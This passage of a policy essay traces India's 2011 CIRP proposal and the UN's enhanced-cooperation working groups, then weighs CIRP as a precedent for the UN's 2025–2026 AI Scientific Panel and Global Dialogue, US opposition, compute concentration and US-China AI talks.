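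Governments tried again after the ten-year WSIS review in December 2015, which asked for a second group. That group first met in Geneva on 30 September 2016. At the end of that day, the US Commerce Department's contract with ICANN for the internet's root functions expired, ending the oldest grievance, the American government's role in the root zone.

The second Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation had the same mix as the first, with 22 governments and 20 other members. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Note on membership* lists India, the US, Russia, Iran, Cuba and the UK among the governments, and ICANN, the Internet Society and IT for Change among the others. Benedicto Fonseca Filho, a Brazilian ambassador, chaired the group. India proposed a central UN body to coordinate the work of other UN organisations and give stakeholders a place to exchange views. India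 also wanted to strengthen ICANN's governmental committee and have it report to the UN every year.

The group gave up in January 2018 after five meetings. According to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018), the members still disagreed about the nature, objectives and scope of enhanced cooperation, and proposals for a new institution were among the hardest to settle. They spent the final meeting looking for wording everyone could accept, then decided to submit no recommendations.

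Richard Hill, a civil society member who wanted change, offers a simple explanation for this in *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues* (Hill, 2018). He thought both camps preferred no report to a bad one. Members satisfied with existing institutions did not want a report that mentioned new ones, while those who wanted a new institution feared that a report without any mention of one would imply that nobody needed it. Hill complained that UN practice would have been to record both views, and he blamed the defenders of the status quo for preventing this. He was not neutral about who was to blame, but his account of the incentives fits the chair's report.

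### What governments decided in December 2025

The twenty-year WSIS review settled the future of the IGF but not the meaning of enhanced cooperation. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted without a vote on 17 December, made the IGF a permanent UN forum with its own secretariat. Governments agreed that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and should continue to follow the Geneva and Tunis texts, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". They recalled the work of the second working group but did not define the term, set up a third group or create an institution.

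CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that some governments had tried to add a governmental track to the IGF with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF refused because they thought this would change the forum's nature. The compromise, in paragraph 101, is a request that the IGF work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". India told the Assembly that the whole text was not ambitious enough, and Iran said it lacked a strong paragraph on enhanced cooperation. Non-governmental groups could not attend the final negotiations, even as silent observers.

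Paragraph 101 may not lead to much. The following spring, a group of experts recommended building a "Government Dialogue" on existing sessions, such as the ministerial meetings that host countries already organise, rather than creating a separate track for governments. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) reports this recommendation in a review by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain. The IGF is due to meet in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, for the first time since it became permanent.

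### Which explanations fit

CIRP's supporters came to blame the oversight clause for the proposal's failure. In *Contribution to the guiding questions agreed during first meeting of the WGEC*, a submission to the second working group, Parminder Jeet Singh (2016) wrote that this one function had attracted a lot of opposition and should be deleted, and that the case for a UN body did not depend on it. The clause did hurt the proposal early on, since it was what most angered the engineers in Nairobi. But the working group could not agree on a new body even after Singh had dropped the clause.

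That test was not quite fair, because Singh kept the Tunis Agenda's task of developing principles for managing critical internet resources. India went further and told the group in January 2017 that governments should dominate policy on those resources. Suspicious engineers could easily have concluded that oversight would return under another name. If India itself had promised to leave ICANN alone, it would have been easier to tell how much of the opposition was about the clause.

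India's lack of allies and its failure to consult best explain why the proposal collapsed so quickly. By the autumn of 2012, the government was defending a plan that its partners had not joined and that much of Indian industry and civil society disliked, so it had little to gain by continuing. But more consultation would probably not have produced a committee. The working groups spent years consulting, and by 2025 the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and China were complaining that the review gave governments no larger role. The Group of 77 is big enough to create a General Assembly committee by majority vote, even over American objections. It has not done so, perhaps because a committee could do little about American companies if the US ignored it.

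The division between India's ministries made the retreat easier. The communications minister encouraged the FICCI panel, and he and his deputy then announced a softer line that the foreign ministry did not follow. This left CIRP without a united sponsor when it most needed one. The division cannot explain why the second working group later failed, because the two ministries had moved closer by the end of 2014. Personnel may have mattered more by then. An anonymous source told Abraham and colleagues that India was less forceful in that group partly because Reddy had been transferred.

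That leaves opposition from powerful states and business, which best explains the repeated failures after 2012. Some of the strongest evidence comes from Milton Mueller, who was glad that enhanced cooperation had failed. In a 2018 post for the Internet Governance Project, he wrote that the US, its closest allies and the existing internet institutions had trivialised enhanced cooperation and obstructed its implementation. People joked that helping an elderly person across the street counted as enhanced cooperation. Mueller thought these tactics might seem dishonest but made strategic sense, because the other side wanted to give governments more power. Hill, who was on the other side, described similar resistance in the working group.

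These opponents accepted two working groups and, in 2025, paragraph 101, so they did not reject everything regardless of wording. They consistently refused a new body in which governments would make policy while others advised. Not all of them were powerful, as the drafts from Mexico and Doria's group show.

### A mixed group and no American contract

Many of CIRP's critics had objected that governments would decide without everyone else, but the working groups produced nothing even though almost half their seats went to non-government members. Mueller concluded that states have too little in common to make global internet policy and that relying on intergovernmental processes is futile. Hill correctly replied, in a comment on the post, that this had not been an ordinary intergovernmental process and that business and civil society members had also disagreed among themselves. The failure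 is little evidence of how a committee of governments with a voting rule would have performed. It shows that including everyone does not help much when members disagree about whether the institution should exist, and that a consensus rule then favours those who are content with the status quo.

Mueller argued that the end of the American contract removed most of the legitimate concerns behind enhanced cooperation, since the US government was now just another member of ICANN's governmental committee. This is largely true of the root zone, although ICANN remained subject to American courts. Eight Indian organisations, including IT for Change, welcomed the change in 2016 and asked for ICANN to receive legal immunity or move some of its functions abroad.

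The US had given up the privilege over the root that had made CIRP easiest to defend, but Singh's main argument no longer depended on it. He asked where a developing country could turn if it had trouble with how a global company handled data within its borders. ICANN does not deal with that, so changing who supervised ICANN could not help. He now thought a committee would be too small for the job and wanted a full UN agency for digital issues with a large research staff.

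Hill also saw a contradiction on the other side. Members who saw no need for a new forum came from much the same camp as the governments that wanted the World Trade Organization, an intergovernmental body less open than the working group, to discuss spam and the free flow of data. This was a contradiction for anyone who had insisted that internet policy belongs only in open forums. The US, however, may have been consistent in preferring venues where it had more bargaining power. In trade talks it could offer access to its market in return for the rules it wanted, whereas in a committee of the General Assembly it would have been one of fifty members, if it had won a seat at all.

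## Whether the proposal is a useful precedent for AI governance at the UN

Campaigners for a UN internet body still drew on CIRP a few years after it failed. In 2014, the Just Net Coalition's *Democratising Global Governance of the Internet* recommended CIRP and the OECD's internet policy committee as models. Several dozen organisations and individuals had formed the coalition in New Delhi that February. The paper kept CIRP's advisory groups, its treaty task and its claim on domain fees, but gave the supervision of ICANN to a separate board of 10 or 15 people with technical expertise. This board could only have advised the bodies that write internet standards, which would have answered much of the engineers' objection to India's plan.

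IT for Change was still asking for a new body in March 2023, when its representative Gurumurthy (2023) told the CSTD that enhanced cooperation "remains unfinished" and that AI and other new technologies had greatly widened the range of policy questions since Tunis. She wanted the twenty-year WSIS review to create a UN body on digital issues, but did not mention CIRP. She also thought the internet's technical governance might need a new oversight arrangement, although in 2016 her colleague Parminder Jeet Singh had wanted to delete CIRP's oversight clause.

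No proposal for a UN body on AI appears to cite CIRP by name. People who compare AI governance with internet governance usually refer to ICANN, the WSIS process or the 2012 treaty conference in Dubai. The direct comparison between CIRP and the UN's AI bodies is new, so neither side in the AI debate has endorsed or answered it.

### What the UN created for AI

Under the UN General Assembly's August 2025 resolution *Terms of reference and modalities*, the UN has two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who summarise research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, civil society and others. Neither body's mandate covers military AI.

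| | CIRP (proposed) | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 governments, with equitable geographical representation | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years, at most two of the same nationality or affiliation | No fixed membership; governments and all relevant stakeholders |
| Non-state groups | Four advisory groups | Experts may apply through an open call; the Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints | Join the plenary, which includes a high-level segment for governments |
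| Mandate | Seven tasks, including making policy, overseeing technical bodies and facilitating treaties | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share good practice |
| Powers | Recommendations to the Assembly; "oversee" left undefined | None; its annual report must be "non-prescriptive" | None |
| Funding | Regular UN budget and a fund drawing on domain fees | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must make public | Same as the Panel |
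| Secretariat | UNCTAD | Staff from across the UN system | Same as the Panel |
| Reporting | Annual report to the Assembly | Annual report to the Dialogue; up to two updates a year to the Assembly | Annual summary by two co-chairs |

The Panel does roughly what CIRP's Research Wing would have done, and the Dialogue is more like the IGF than CIRP. Neither has CIRP's main job, which was to let governments make policy together. The closest the resolution comes to this is requiring the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, taking other stakeholders' contributions into account. India proposed the same division of roles between governments and other stakeholders in 2011. But these consultations will happen only once, and the resulting text will mainly feed into the review of the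 Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments promised to create the two bodies. During that review, at the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether either body continues.

The phrase "equal footing" has returned too. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the Panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing" regardless of technological capacity. Like India in 2011, he meant equality among governments, but in access to scientific knowledge, whereas India wanted an equal part in decisions.

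The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The participants made no decisions. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging on four very general points: AI holds promise for development if countries build the capacity to use it; large gaps in computing power and skills persist; human rights, and children especially, need protection; and nobody can govern AI alone.

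The preparations showed more disagreement. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. CIRP's advisory groups might well have disagreed with its member governments in the same way, and the governments could then have decided alone.

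### The case that AI repeats the gap of 2011

Supporters of a stronger UN role can argue that a few countries and companies are again making the important decisions, and that developing countries again have nowhere to take part in them. The Group of 77 and China came close to this position in the 2025 negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the civil society group Global Partners Digital, reports that in June the bloc said it could not support the draft. The bloc wanted member states to have primacy in AI governance and the new institutions to concentrate on helping developing countries with their own policies and laws. Global Partners Digital complained that this left little room for anyone else.

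The bloc accepted the final text in August. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, called the "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" key. He warned other governments not to mistake the bloc's flexibility for a compromise on its core priorities.

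The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition on the same side of the debate, went further on substance. In its written submission to the first Dialogue, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it asked governments to replace voluntary safety commitments with binding standards. An independent mechanism would require risk assessments before companies release high-risk systems and audits afterwards. The forum also wanted public money for a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres that would build AI capabilities in the Global South.

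But the forum, whose members include IT for Change, did not ask for a committee of governments. It wanted non-governmental groups to have at least half the time in the Dialogue's sessions. It also wanted the summary to record disagreements as well as agreements, as Richard Hill had wanted the second working group on enhanced cooperation to do.

The G77 has therefore kept India's argument that governments should lead, while the forum has kept its argument for public rules for powerful companies. They agree most on providing money and technical capacity to poorer countries. CIRP would have done little about this, because its funds were meant mainly for research.

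Several of the forum's members had also worried that the new bodies would be too weak. In IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Submission to the UN Survey*, they asked that the Panel recommend policies and warned governments not to use the two institutions as "superficial advisory bodies" to delay regulation. The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, later declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence.

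### The case against another UN centre

Fiona Alexander, a former technology policy official at the US Commerce Department, drew the opposite lesson from the internet in a July 2024 article for the think tank CEPA. She was responding to a UN advisory board's draft report, which proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, a global AI fund and an AI office in New York. She accused UN headquarters of secrecy. She wrote that the board had consulted outsiders but ignored most of what they said, and that UN officials were pushing through a related agreement using a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a government objects. She saw a precedent in Western governments' resistance to Russia, China and Arab states at the 2012 Dubai conference.

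Alexander's complaint about consultation is strong, and it resembles the one Indian critics made about CIRP. Her argument from the Dubai conference is weaker because the ITU, which held it, is a specialised UN agency, and she wanted the UN to build on the work of its specialised agencies because she considered them more open than headquarters. Governments also later created much less than she had feared. The 2025 resolution provides for one Dialogue a year and does not set up the fund or the office.

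The US government opposes even this smaller version. It let the resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay voting against.

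The Panel has almost none of the features that critics attacked in CIRP. It has no member governments, oversees nobody, negotiates no treaties and has no claim on anyone's fees. This was enough to win the votes of American allies in Europe and Asia, but not that of the US. Careful drafting is therefore unlikely to win US support for an intergovernmental AI body, at least under the present administration. The vote is weaker evidence about 2011, when a different president was in office and the main dispute was over a privilege the US already held.

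### Whether a committee would displace anything

Much of the anger at CIRP came from people who already ran a working system. AI has no equivalent of ICANN or the regional address registries. In *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, Komaitis and Hickock (2025) describe a Geneva workshop whose participants pointed out that AI governance lacks the internet's long institutional history. It is taking shape through a patchwork of initiatives from the UN, the OECD, the European Union, the G7 and others. A subscriber to an ICANN mailing list, who signed only as Paul, had made a similar point to Alexander. He wrote that opponents of a UN role in the internet could defend a system with a 30-year history, and asked what they could offer for AI.

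The engineers' objection of 2011 is much weaker for AI. Some organisations do technical work on AI that a committee could disrupt. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with leading companies to test their models before release, and one of the ITU's study groups works on benchmarks. But none of these organisations does a job that only one body can do for the whole world, as ICANN does for the root zone.

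AI developers have no common contract like the ones ICANN has with domain registries, so a UN committee on AI would depend on national governments to turn its recommendations into law.

### Control by a few companies and two countries

Tanner and colleagues cite the Panel's finding that the US has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. These figures make Singh's claim that a few countries and companies decide for everyone else easier to defend than it was in 2011.

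James Görgen, a public policy specialist, argues in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* that concentration also undermines the multistakeholder alternative. Civil society groups and small companies could take part in internet governance without owning much of the internet, but he thinks nobody can take part in AI governance as an equal without billions of dollars in processing power, data and talent. He prefers a multilateral process because governments would at least be formally equal and could negotiate binding rules.

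Görgen's argument explains why weaker countries might want a committee, but not why stronger ones would obey it. The Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) asks what leverage the rest of the world has over a handful of AI labs, and mentions Europe's wealthy markets and India's many consumers. Those markets are probably the best source of leverage. A committee could help countries agree on common conditions for selling AI services to their citizens, much as IT for Change had wanted for consumer protection. The countries could apply these conditions without American consent, but they would need to keep to them even when the US or a large company offered one country a better deal.

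Companies now have a more prominent place in the UN system than CIRP would have given them. In July 2026, the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it does not give companies the vote on regulation that Singh had warned against. But it does give large companies access to heads of state, which the smaller groups in the Dialogue lack.

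### Two weeks a year

A committee that met for two weeks a year would find it harder to keep up with AI than with domain names, which changed much more slowly. The Panel reported that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between annual meetings.

A committee on CIRP's timetable could not set technical limits for particular models or respond during an incident. It could address slower-changing questions, such as who should pay for computing power in poor countries or whether companies should be required to report serious accidents. CIRP could also have called extra sessions, and its Research Wing would have worked between meetings. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, so it is less able to follow the technology than CIRP would have been.

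The UN set up the Panel fairly quickly. Governments decided to create it on 22 September 2024, and its members' terms began less than 17 months later, on 12 February 2026. India had allowed 18 months for CIRP. But the Panel only advises, and governments would probably have needed longer to agree on the powers of a policy-making committee.

### Working without the United States

The Panel shows that a UN body for AI can operate despite US opposition if its job is to inform. Five months after the US voted against it, the Panel published its first report. The US even took part in the Geneva Dialogue, where an adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption and economic growth.

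A UN body that tried to restrict AI companies would have a harder time, because most of the computing power is in the United States, which rejects the UN's authority over AI. The body could influence American companies only indirectly, through conditions that other countries set for selling in their markets, or through evidence that American legislators or courts chose to use.

A UN committee on AI might also have a Chinese competitor. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China did not offer the developing world a comparable internet organisation when India proposed CIRP. A UN committee without the US would now have to persuade some of the same governments that it was worth their time, although its wider membership might help.

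### Where India stands now

In its main statements on AI in 2026, India did not ask for anything like CIRP. It hosted an AI summit in New Delhi that February, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the resulting declaration. Ninety countries, including the US and China, endorsed it, as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. They supported a "multistakeholder approach" and voluntary initiatives on access to AI, skills, science and security. The declaration does not mention the UN, and Görgen reports that this made Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, reluctant to sign.

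On 20 February, India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors. Görgen considers this the more important of the two documents, since members can expect help buying advanced American chips. A government that wants those chips has a good reason not to sponsor a UN committee that the US would oppose.

India's diplomats still publicly support the UN. At the Geneva Dialogue, the junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called the UN the appropriate platform for consensus on AI governance. The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse* quotes him as calling the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although the resolution does not make it one. A few weeks earlier, in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*, India's UN ambassador Parvathaneni (2026) asked the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and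 avoid "political negotiation or policy prescription".

This fits India's old view that experts advise and governments make policy, though it may look like a retreat from 2011. The bigger change is that India no longer says where at the UN governments should make that policy. There is also some continuity in who speaks for India. The head of the IT ministry signed Pax Silica and the foreign ministry spoke at the UN, which resembles the division of 2012. But the foreign ministry also published the New Delhi declaration, so the two ministries may be pursuing different parts of one policy.

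### Talks between the US and China

The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, have started to discuss AI without the UN. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular exchange on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not fully agree on terminology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments and shows that China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue".

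The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The UN could not have reached this agreement through the Panel or the Dialogue, because governments had kept military AI out of both.

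A direct channel also works better in an emergency than an annual meeting in Geneva. But the other 191 UN members have no seat in these talks, which may produce some of the rules that affect them. Singh made the same complaint about the OECD and the Council of Europe, even though those bodies had dozens of members.
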